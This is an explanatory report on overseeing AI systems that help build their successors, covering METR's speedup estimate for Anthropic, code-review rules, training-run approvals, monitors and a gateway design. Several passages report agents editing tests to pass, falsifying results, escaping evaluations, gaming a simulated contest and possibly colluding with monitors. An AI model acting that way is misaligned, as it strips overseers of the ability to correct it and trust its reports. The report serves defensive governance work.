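METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how well an outsider can measure how fast a company is improving its models when the company cooperates. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI usage, which it used mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

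The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. An earlier estimate was about 1.7, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes the increase to the inclusion of data on unreleased models.

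Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It is unclear how far this applies to messier work.

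METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI now accounted for about 80% of it, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Anthropic would then meet a threshold of 2 if all progress counted, but would fall just short, at 1.8, if only AI's contribution counted.

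Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. The company said the redacted material could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

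Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed its twofold threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

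Anthropic said publicly in its August report that the speedup was still below two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had exceeded two overall, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A sharp threshold gives a company a reason to report which side it is on even when it cannot tell.

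A trigger set at twice the old pace of progress may also come later than it seems. Cotra reasons that progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. If computing power supplied half of the old progress and still grows at its old rate, better methods must contribute three times as much as before to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour must speed up perhaps tenfold.

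Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, but such reports have the usual weaknesses of surveys, and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. If it is even roughly right, people will be reviewing much faster research for some time before measured progress doubles.

### A set of triggers that a company could use

The invented company could adopt the following triggers. Suppose its approvers currently spend an hour on each of the 400 changes to protected components. The numbers in the table are judgements, and the company should revisit them after a year of use.

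| What the company measures | Stricter review begins when | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model matches the company's researchers on half of a private set of research tasks, or the test can no longer register gains | Before internal use of each new model |
| Automation | Staff adopt AI's recommendation unchanged in a quarter of decisions on training, computing power and release | Every quarter |
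| Oversight | Average review time for a protected change falls below 45 minutes | Every month |
| Speed | The company cannot rule out that progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much | After each new model |
| Incidents | An agent tries to disable a monitor or falsify a test, even if it fails | At once |

The oversight trigger could be met without any new model. If protected changes rose to 600 a quarter and the approvers still had 400 hours, each change would get 40 minutes of review instead of an hour. Better review tools might make the shorter review as good, but the company would have to demonstrate that.

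The speed trigger is worded so that the burden of proof falls on the company when estimates are uncertain. In METR's assessment, the upper end of the interval was about one and a half times the central estimate. With equally wide uncertainty, stricter review would begin at a central estimate of about 1.4. A company that considers this too early can narrow the interval by collecting better data.

Any one trigger should be enough to begin stricter review. If three triggers each detected a dangerous change 70% of the time and failed independently, all three would miss it in fewer than 3% of cases. But capability tests and speed measures often use the same benchmarks and can fail together, so the triggers also need to draw on other evidence, such as review hours and decision records.

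Having several triggers also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of the three triggers had a 10% chance of going off needlessly in a given quarter, at least one would do so in about 27% of quarters. The first response should therefore be tolerable, with outside reviewers examining the evidence and all agent-written changes in the elevated tier getting strict review in the meantime. Rules on waiting between model generations can require a halt only if a second trigger of a different kind goes off or the reviewers cannot explain the first.

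Someone outside the research teams should calculate the numbers and declare when a trigger has been met. That person should not be able to cancel the stricter review alone. The review should end only when the outside reviewers agree in writing that the cause is gone or that the company has enough oversight to deal with it.

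## Rules for changes to code

Once a company knows which changes need strict review, it must decide what has to happen before anyone merges them. Two existing standards for secure software contain many of the rules it needs. One is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a public specification for showing how software was produced and that nobody tampered with it. Its source track covers changes to code, and its build track covers the step that turns code into a runnable program.

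The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the other standard, the Secure Software Development Framework. In April 2026, NIST's web page *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* still listed version 1.1 as final. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft update. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is the supplement for AI.

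SLSA lists what a company must do to reach each level, so an auditor can check a repository (the system that stores code and its history) against the list. The NIST framework deliberately lets companies decide how far to apply each practice based on risk, cost and feasibility, which makes it hard for an auditor to conclude that a company has failed.

The requirements about records apply to AI authors almost unchanged. SLSA's *Source* requires a history that nobody can quietly rewrite, an exact identifier for every version, and provenance that the system records when the change is made. The requirements about people are harder to apply, because SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human who may propose and approve changes, and puts automation in a separate category, the "trusted robot". The AI supplement treats human-written and AI-generated code the same, on the assumption that someone should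 evaluate all code before use. That is reasonable for finding security holes, which is the framework's purpose, but to guard against runaway self-improvement, a company also needs to know which changes its AI systems made.

### Authorship and responsibility

> Clause 1. Every change request must identify the AI model and the agent session that wrote any part of it.

With this label, an auditor can measure how much of a protected component AI wrote, and the company can find everything a model touched if that model is later found to be faulty. The agent's tooling should automatically attach the label and a link to the agent's transcript. Labels usually go missing when an engineer copies code out of a chat window and submits it under their own name. One remedy is to treat every change as AI-written unless a person declares otherwise. At the invented company, that assumption would be right for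 16,000 of the 20,000 changes a quarter, and a wrong label on the rest would do little harm. Neither SLSA nor the NIST framework requires such a label, although SLSA's provenance includes the contributors.

> Clause 2. One named person must be responsible for each protected change. Before the review, that person must write down the purpose of the change and how it could affect a successor model.

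The NIST draft recommends tracing every change to an individual account, but that account may belong to an agent. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does the work. The paper also acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. A written statement gives approvers and auditors something to compare with the code, though it doesn't settle what those criteria should be. The clause fails when the engineer has the agent write the statement too, or when the named person is a manager who answers for so many changes that naming them serves no purpose.

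### Approval

> Clause 3. Two people, neither of whom wrote the change or instructed the agent that wrote it, must approve the final version of every change to a protected component.

This is stricter than SLSA's highest source level, Level 4, which accepts either two reviewers or an uploader and one reviewer, as long as both are trusted persons. Counting the uploader makes sense if they wrote the code and so know what is in it. But an engineer could upload an agent's code under their own name and meet the requirement with one colleague's approval, even if only the colleague had read the code.

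The evidence of review is two approvals tied to one exact version of the code. A common failure is that someone makes a small edit after the second approval, and nobody reads it before it is merged. SLSA prevents this by requiring approval of the final revision, including any changes made during the review.

SLSA also allows a company to exempt a trusted robot permanently from two-person review. A standard for protected components should not allow this for AI agents. SLSA requires that no one person can influence a trusted robot's identity or code, but one person can influence what an AI agent does by writing its instructions or a web page that it reads. SLSA's list of threats takes the safer position that two people should review all changes, even those that robots write.

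> Clause 4. Whoever writes a protected change must not approve it or alter the tests used to evaluate it. Two agents that run on the same model count as one author.

An author who misunderstands a task may build the same misunderstanding into the test, and the code will then pass. Two agents on the same model are likely to share some misunderstandings, so the clause treats them as one author. An auditor can check compliance by looking at which files are in each change request and who wrote each test. An agent typically breaks the clause when a test blocks its change and it edits the test because it has decided that the test is wrong.

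The existing standards are only partly adequate. The AI supplement recommends that each design be reviewed by both an automated process and a qualified person who was not involved in it, while NIST's draft general framework accepts either. The draft also lets each organisation choose between code review, done by a person, and code analysis, done by tools. A company could therefore follow the draft without anyone reading its code.

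> Clause 5. No agent may approve or merge a change to the permissions, limits or protected instructions of any agent, including itself.

An agent that could widen its own permissions could get around every other clause. The access system should record who granted each permission, for what task and until when. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), recommends limiting an agent's access to what its task requires.

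People usually get around a rule against approving their own changes indirectly. For example, someone who controls both a personal account and a robot account with review rights can write a change with one and approve it with the other. SLSA suggests either barring robots from contributing and reviewing, or requiring more human reviews. A company could also bar its agents only from approving changes, since it would struggle to bar them from contributing if they write 80% of its changes.

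### Builds and release

> Clause 6. Authors and approvers must sign each protected change, and the build system must sign each program that it builds from one.

A digital signature is a value calculated from a file with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it, and changing a single character of the file makes it invalid. Signatures show that the running program came from the code that people approved.

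SLSA's *Build* track has three levels. At Level 1 the provenance exists but is trivial to forge. At Level 2 a hosted build system signs it. At Level 3 the system also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from user-defined build steps. Forging the provenance should then take an attack beyond the ability of "most adversaries". Agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in the summer of 2026, so a company shouldn't assume that its own agents are incapable of such an attack.

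A signature requirement fails if an agent can use someone else's key. An agent running on an engineer's laptop may be able to produce a valid signature in the engineer's name. Agents should have their own keys, and people should approve changes with a hardware security key that they have to touch.

> Clause 7. A second machine, under separate administration, must rebuild each protected program from the approved code and produce an identical file.

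If an attacker or an agent takes over the build system, that system can sign a program that doesn't match the approved code. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same code gives the same file on any suitable machine, building the program again elsewhere exposes the mismatch. The check compares the two files' fingerprints, short codes that identify their exact contents. Builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a date stamp, and staff who see a mismatch every day learn to ignore it. The company has to remove those causes before the check is of much use.

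The clause covers the programs that train and grade a model but not the model's weights, which can differ between runs because of rounding alone. The AI supplement acknowledges that companies can track code well but run into limits once training begins. It advises them to document whatever their secure development practices do not cover.

> Clause 8. A protected change must go through a limited trial before wider use.

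> Clause 9. Before that wider use, the company must rehearse a return to the previous version.

The NIST draft adds a practice for updates that includes staged releases, waiting periods for feedback and automatic return to the last working configuration. It covers software that companies send to customers, but it also suits internal tools. The company should keep the results of each stage and of the rehearsal. A trial that is too short can miss an effect that a model learns gradually.

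Rolling back the code does not restore the model, so the company also needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from before the new code took effect. An agent could abuse rollback to bring back an old version with a weaker monitor. The draft recommends protection against unauthorised returns to vulnerable versions, so the company should keep a list of versions that are still safe to use. One person should be able to stop a job or return to a version on that list, since waiting for a second approval could be dangerous, but resuming the job should require approval from two people.

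### How the repository enforces the clauses

A repository can enforce some rules by blocking merges that break them, while a rule in a staff handbook or an agent's instructions works only if everyone follows it. *REQUIREMENTS MAPPING*, the documentation for a tool that checks repositories against SLSA, lists the settings for Level 4. Every change needs a change request and at least one approval, and the people who own that part of the code must review it. A new edit cancels earlier approvals, and someone has to approve the latest edit. One approval is enough because SLSA counts the uploader as one of the two people it requires, so a company that wants two independent approvers must require two approvals.

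SLSA applies Level 4 to a whole branch, a line of development such as the main version of the codebase. If all 20,000 changes at the invented company went into one branch, two people would have to review each one. The company therefore keeps its protected components in a separate repository, which receives only the 400 changes.

That repository still relies on ordinary code from elsewhere. It should specify the exact version of everything it borrows, and moving to a newer version should count as a protected change. SLSA supports this, because an approval in one repository does not carry over to another. However, SLSA also lists Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to borrowed code, as an example of a robot with a permanent exemption from review. Here, that exemption would let unreviewed code into a protected component.

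The settings offer little protection unless the company also controls who can change them. An administrator in a hurry, or an agent with an administrator's password, could switch off the approval rule, merge a change and switch the rule back on within a minute. SLSA therefore requires controls to be continuous. If a control lapses, the company can claim it only from a new starting point, and any version merged during the lapse resets the record. An auditor can then see that something happened, but perhaps only months later, after a model has learned from the change.

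To prevent such a lapse, the invented company should treat the settings as a protected component and require two people to change them. Repository administrators shouldn't approve changes in the repository, and agents shouldn't have administrator rights at all. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and having both people and AI systems try to break the controls before an organization relies on them. The company could repeat this test every month by having someone attempt a forbidden merge.

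Somebody will still have ultimate control over the servers. The company can divide that control between two departments and report every settings change to people outside the research teams, but it can't remove the risk entirely.

### One change to a grader, step by step

Suppose the invented company is training a successor model to write programs. A grader runs each program on 20 hidden tests, allowing ten seconds per test, and awards 1 if the program passes all of them and 0 otherwise. An engineer notices that some correct but slow programs get 0, and asks an agent to fix this.

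The agent submits a change request for code that skips any test that times out and scores the program on the rest. Slow programs now get credit, but a program that passes 12 tests and stalls on the other 8 also gets the full score of 1. Reinforcement learning would teach the successor to stall whenever it couldn't find the answer.

The repository immediately blocks the request because of two other edits, not this loophole. The agent has edited a test of the grader, which clause 4 forbids, and a settings file that would let it restart grading jobs, which clause 5 leaves to humans. The agent removes both edits and resubmits the rest. The person who manages access considers the restart permission separately and refuses it because the engineer can restart the jobs.

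Someone outside the research teams then reads the agent's transcript to see whether the agent was trying to falsify a test. If it was, the company would apply stricter review across all its teams. The engineer had told the agent to update the tests as needed, and the agent had described its edit openly, so the reader records the edit as a mistake.

With the agent's edit gone, the original test fails, because it requires a program that runs out of time to get 0. The engineer thinks the test is out of date, but under clause 4 that decision belongs to the colleague who maintains the tests. The colleague runs the old and new graders on the same 1,000 saved programs and finds that 90 of them go from 0 to 1. The colleague then reruns those 90 programs with five minutes per test. Sixty pass every test, so they deserved the higher mark, but the other 30 still don't finish.

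The repository requires approval from both the owner of the grading code and a member of the safety testing team who doesn't work on this model. Both must see the engineer's statement, the changed lines, the agent's instructions, the failed test and the comparison of marks. SLSA requires the repository to show reviewers clearly what a change would do if accepted. For most code the changed lines are enough, but for a grader the important result is how the marks change, so reviewers also need the comparison.

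In this case the changed lines look harmless. The owner reads them, assumes the failed test is out of date and approves the change on Monday afternoon without opening the comparison. The safety tester opens the comparison on Tuesday, sees that 30 stalled programs received full marks and sends the request back.

The agent's second version raises the limit to a minute per test and again counts running out of time as a failure. The owner's approval lapses because the code has changed. In a new comparison, 55 of the 60 slow programs get 1 and none of the 30 stalled ones do. The original test passes unedited. Both people approve this version on Wednesday.

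The build system builds and signs the new grader, and a second machine produces an identical file. Throughout Thursday, the new grader marks the same programs as the old one, while training continues to use the old grader's marks. Engineers save a checkpoint and practice switching back to the old grader. On Friday morning, they switch to the new one.

The company keeps a record of the change in storage that the agent can't write to. The record includes both versions of the change, the blocked edits, the agent transcript, the engineer's statement, the comparisons, the signatures, the results of the trial and rehearsal, and every approval, including the one that lapsed. An auditor who finds many approvals like the owner's first one has reason to ask how carefully the owner reads changes. The record also shows exactly when training began to use the new grader, so if someone later finds another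 fault, the company will know which checkpoint to go back to.

### What the delay costs

Under ordinary review, the first version could have gone into use by Monday lunchtime with its loophole intact. The strict rules delayed a sound version until Friday. Training continued in the meantime with a grader that misgraded about 6% of programs, so the four-day delay probably did little harm.

Delays slow work more when each change depends on the one before. Five grader changes in a row, at four days each, would take 20 of the roughly 85 working days between new models.

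Suppose a faulty grader leads to ten working days of retraining once someone notices the fault. If training has to wait four days for each review, the reviews save time overall only if they catch such a fault in more than two out of five changes. Engineers and agents presumably introduce such faults less often than that. With approvers on call and a shorter trial, each review might take one day, and reviews would break even if they caught a fault in one change out of ten, which still seems high.

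Strict review is therefore hard to justify by the time it saves. A stronger argument for it is that people may otherwise never notice the fault. Clymer and colleagues warn that AI agents could insert bugs into research code or plant harmful material in training data, and an honest mistake can do similar damage. A successor that had learned to stall might write code and grade answers for the next model, in which case ten days of retraining would underestimate the harm.

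Reviewers can keep up as long as the protected list stays short. At an hour per change, split between the two approvers, 400 changes take 400 hours a quarter, less than one person's full-time work. Applying the same rule to all 20,000 changes would take about 38 full-time reviewers. They would spend most of their time on changes like the corrected help page, where a mistake is easy to see and reverse.

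Applying strict rules to every change would also encourage people to avoid them. An engineer who has to wait four days to correct a help page will ask for an exemption, and an administrator who grants such requests every day may not notice when one request concerns the grader.

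## Rules for training runs and new models

Two people can approve every protected change in a quarter without anyone deciding whether the company should train a model with those changes. A change request doesn't show how large the training run will be, which existing model will grade the answers, or what the new model may do. A standard therefore also needs approvals for the whole run and for the resulting model.

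### A written plan before the run

A bad plan is easier to reject before the company has spent heavily on it, and a stopping rule is easier to agree on before anyone has seen results. Suppose the example company wants a successor model that writes better programs. In its plan, the company counts the computing power of the main training run as 100 units.

| Part of the plan | What the invented company writes |
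|---|---|
| Purpose | Complete more long programming tasks, with hacking ability below a stated score |
| Starting point | Exact versions of the current weights, data, graders and scaffold |
| Changes staff may make during the run | Replace failed machines, remove duplicate documents, adjust the size of each training step by up to a fifth |
| Changes that need a new approval | Any new data source, grader or test, and any change to how agents propose improvements |
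| Computing budget | 100 units for the main run, 20 for trial runs, 30 for producing data and grading answers |
| Stop conditions | The budget runs out, logging fails for ten minutes, or the model cheats on more than 2% of trap tasks |
| Authority | Anyone on call may stop the run, but two people outside the research team must agree to resume it |

A trap task is one the model can pass by cheating, for example by editing the test. The 2% limit is a matter of judgement, but fixing it in advance keeps engineers from deciding afterwards that 3% is fine.

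The budget covers more than the main run because agents can use a lot of computing power to write practice tasks and grade answers. Keep the Future Human, an essay that argues for controls on computing power, proposes counting every computation that could have changed a given model output, including data preparation and training, unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect. Under this conservative rule, the invented company's run counts as up to 150 units, and a limit on the main run alone would leave out a third of that.

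### Approving a range of changes in advance

The plan lets staff make some changes without asking again, an approach that has a precedent in medical regulation. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. A maker that stays within an approved plan doesn't have to apply again for each change. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, a plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

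For example, a company that sells software for finding bleeding on brain scans might get approval to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. That approval would not cover training the software to find tumours.

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

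A company can borrow the form of these plans, which tie each permitted change to a test and send everything else back for full review. But the comparison with AI development fails in several ways. The brain-scan software has one intended use, and experts can label the test scans correctly, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and nobody can assemble a complete set of test cases for situations nobody has foreseen. The scanning software also takes no part in designing its next version or the tests for it. Finally, both regimes mainly concern products headed to customers, but a successor model can start shaping the next one while it is still inside the company.

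Changes to the improvement process itself are the least suitable for advance approval. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a research survey, finds limited evidence about systems that revise their own improvement procedures and then use the revised version. Nobody can yet say what range of such changes would be safe, so the invented company's plan always sends them back for approval.

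### Checks during the run

The invented company saves a copy of the weights after each tenth of the run and tests it while training continues. If the run lasts 60 days and each set of tests takes two, the company will find any fault the tests can detect within about eight days after it first appears. Pausing the run for every set of tests would avoid training a faulty model further during testing, but would lengthen the run by up to 20 days.

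The tests should compare results with the plan's predictions. A sudden gain in performance deserves as much attention as a drop, because a model that has found a loophole in its grader often looks like one that has learned quickly.

Someone must also check that computing power is used as planned. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, Clymer and colleagues recommend tools for detecting agents that misuse it on a large scale, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run or researching ways around their monitors. The tools have to work even against an agent that tries to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agent is trustworthy. One easy check is to compare the scheduler's records with the machines' electricity use. An agent that has altered the scheduler would probably not control the electricity meter as well, although a small job's electricity use could fall within the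 measurement error.

A half-trained model can do useful work, such as grading answers or writing practice tasks for the rest of its own training. The company should treat this as internal use of a new model. Otherwise the model could influence its own training for weeks before anyone formally approved it.

### Comparing a new model with the old ones

When the run ends, the company needs to know whether the new model has become worse in some respect as it grew more capable. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way to measure this over many rounds of self-improvement. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, had up to 20 rounds to improve each answer on 63 programming tasks, 63 school mathematics problems and 63 questions designed to draw out common falsehoods.

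After each round, a program compared the new answer with the model's first one and calculated a Goal Drift Index:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each term measures how far the answers have moved. The distribution term compares collections of answers rather than single ones. The researchers chose the weights to match human judgements of which answers had drifted, and set the alarm level at 0.44. They also checked the answers against explicit rules, such as that code must be valid and facts must not be made up. The process was supposed to stop if drift passed the alarm level, if the risk of losing earlier gains became too high, or if an answer broke every rule.

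| Type of task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The model improved least and broke the most rules on the questions about truth. It made up facts in 91 of the 170 violations and was overconfident in 48. A program can easily check rules about code but not rules about truth, so a company's review of a new model will probably also be weakest on truth.

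The experiment provides little evidence about training a successor, because the model's weights never changed. Each round gave the same model a new prompt that listed the faults in its last answer. That feedback came partly from comparing the answer with the correct solution, which a company doesn't have for most of the work it gives its models. The experiment had no comparison run without the safeguards, so the claim that they limited drift is untested. Some of the figures also conflict. The paper reports in one place that 27.5% of tasks settled on a stable answer and in another that 91.5% did, and it gives the number of tasks used to set the alarm level as both 6 and 18. It attributes 117 setbacks to a single task, though no task had more than 20 rounds.

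The index can be misleading. An answer that doubles in length and gains a list may score higher than one that adds a single false sentence. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index measures distance from the starting model, so it may miss a problem the starting model already had.

A company should compare each new model with both its current model and an older one that it has kept unchanged, because small declines can add up. Suppose a company trains three models a year and lets each score up to one percentage point lower on honesty tests than the one before. After three years, its latest model could score nine points lower than the model it started with, even though every new model had passed its comparison with the previous one.

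The tests also have to be large enough. If the old model answers 970 of 1,000 questions honestly and the new one 955, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in thirteen comparisons. With the same percentages on 4,000 questions, it would do so less than once in a thousand comparisons. An average can also hide a problem, so *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recommends separate results for different groups of people.

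### Sign-off, halting and restoring

A person should approve the successor before anyone uses it for work inside the company. Public release is too late, because by then the model may have written much of the next model's training code. At the invented company, the research director and a safety lead outside the research teams both sign the approval. They can approve the model in steps, first for isolated testing, then for use by a few teams without access to protected components, and only then for work on the next model.

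The model under review must have no control over the people and systems that approve it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) rules out approval by any authority that the proposed update could change or replace. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues, from a mathematical model, that safeguards can't be the final barrier if the system can rewrite them, so the human veto and the mechanisms behind it must be kept where the system has no write access.

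Companies can halt training, at least for a while. After the pause in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused training again before the end of September, as Parekh (2026) reported in *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*. The invented company rehearses a halt every quarter, including for jobs that restart automatically, and times how long the last job takes to stop.

Restoring an earlier model is harder than halting a run. Suppose the company discovers in week nine that a copy of the model saved in week five had learned to falsify test results. By then the copy has written 2,000 practice tasks and 60 small tools and has graded 300,000 answers. Restoring the week-four weights leaves all of this work in place. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that skills, workflows and successors derived from an unsafe source may remain affected after the source is gone. The company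 therefore needs a list of everything each model has produced, so that when it removes a model it can also remove or recheck that model's work.

### One design that combines the approvals

In December 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), a design that combines most of these controls into one system. Ginns, Preston and Murray describe it as, to their knowledge, the first practical and integrated attempt to manage recursive self-improvement while keeping human oversight. They think oversight in nuclear power, aviation and finance assumes that people can understand the work, that they can keep up with it, and that someone is accountable for it, and that recursive self-improvement undermines all three.

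In the design, an AI model that does research works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. It can affect things outside the sandbox only through a single gateway, which is ordinary software, not an AI model. The gateway permits only operations that people have approved in advance. It records every action in a log that shows any tampering, and a copy of the log goes outside the company. Because the gateway carries out the action itself, the model can't propose one thing and do another.

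Before a project starts, human researchers sort the expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work proceeds at full speed. People must approve a written case for anything harder to reverse, such as a change to the next model's training process or tests.

Two AI monitors watch the research model. The first comes from the same company and checks every action before it happens. Ginns and colleagues argue that only a model of similar ability could check everything, but acknowledge that such a model might share the research model's blind spots or collude with it. The second monitor, from a different AI provider, must approve every action that isn't routine and checks samples of the routine ones. It reports to an outside review panel, which reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board.

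Any monitor can freeze a training run on its own. Only a person on the outside panel can lift the freeze, so nobody at the company can overrule it. Creating or deploying a successor model always requires human approval.

The automatic freeze addresses the risk that people will see warnings too late. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) recounts a Google DeepMind experiment with a hundred AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the loophole, and people read the complaints only after the collapse.

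Ginns and colleagues tested their design in thought experiments on five imagined incidents, each based on something AI systems had done in real experiments. They reasoned that the design would stop three of the incidents before they took effect. This is not a success rate, because they chose the incidents themselves and the tests involved neither a working gateway nor a model trying to get around it.

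The design depends first on the gateway being the only way out. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), Verma notes that agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, and argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Advance approval also gives less protection than it seems to if the approved operations are broad. For example, "run this program" could be a single operation, but its risk depends entirely on the program.

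The monitors are another weak point. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 2 December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. A second provider's monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* cautions that a different checker isn't necessarily independent. Companies may also refuse to let a rival's model read their research, and Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that a company would have to be willing, or legally required, to allow it.

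Sampling gives little protection against a single harmful action wrongly classed as routine. If the second monitor checks 2% of routine actions, it has a 2% chance of checking a harmful one that the first monitor missed. If the agent repeats the action 50 times, the chance of checking at least one instance rises to about 64%. Sorting actions into tiers therefore matters more than sampling, and people have to sort them before they know what the research will involve.

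False alarms could also weaken the system. If agents at the invented company took 10,000 actions an hour and the monitors wrongly froze a run once in every 100,000 actions, the panel would have to review a freeze about every ten hours. The company would press for less sensitive monitors, and a tired panel might start to lift freezes without much thought. A trial on real work could measure how often this happens, and would be worth running before any law required the full design.

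### The minimum safeguards and what companies have adopted

Clymer and colleagues published a much shorter list in April 2025, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. It has four recommendations, two for each of two thresholds:

1. Before AI agents automate most internal research, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models.
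2. By the same point, they should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power.
3. Before agents can dramatically speed up progress toward catastrophic abilities, developers should rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge.
4. By that point, they should also have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical software, including a model's weights.

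A company reaches the first threshold when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic has passed it. If, as Cotra assumes, doubling output takes four times the labour, losing half the staff would cut output by about 29%. By METR's rough figures, losing the AI would lower the pace of progress from about 2 to 1.2, a drop of 40%.

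The second threshold is more extreme. Within about a year, agents would have to gain the ability to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions, needing less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and only a handful of helpers with ordinary technical skills. The paper acknowledges that this may never happen and describes both thresholds as aids to communication rather than binding triggers.

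Companies have adopted parts of the list. On the second recommendation, AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). But these monitors often run on the developer's own models. The post proposes that outside evaluators test whether the monitors cover every internal use, would detect a rogue agent, and can be trusted.

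On the third point, Meta's promised summaries for the authorities are a partial step, as is California's requirement that large developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to a state office. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counted three states with laws on safety frameworks by August 2026 in its *Frontier AI Framework* (ARI, 2026). But periodic summaries are slower than the rapid disclosure Clymer and colleagues had in mind. On the fourth point, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise tighter security at their thresholds, but Clymer and colleagues expected that defending against the most capable attackers would take years.

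The first recommendation is the hardest to verify because a company can show that it has monitors and locks more easily than it can show that its staff understand how the next model is being trained. The paper estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started when the paper was published would not be ready before the spring of 2027.

### A wait between generations

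None of these approvals limits how quickly one generation of models can follow another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a limit in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposal, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The case for waiting is that new generations of models could start to arrive much faster. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, while copies of an AI system could add the equivalent of millions more. Years of progress might then take only months. Clymer and colleagues use the term "adaptation lag" for the resulting danger that safety measures and governments fall behind what the models can do.

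A wait before researchers can use a new model would slow a company more when progress is faster. Suppose a new generation takes 120 days of work with the current model. Researchers keep using the current model during the wait, then switch to the new one.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Without a wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 80 days | 100 days | 110 days |
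| 5 times | 24 days | 72 days | 96 days |

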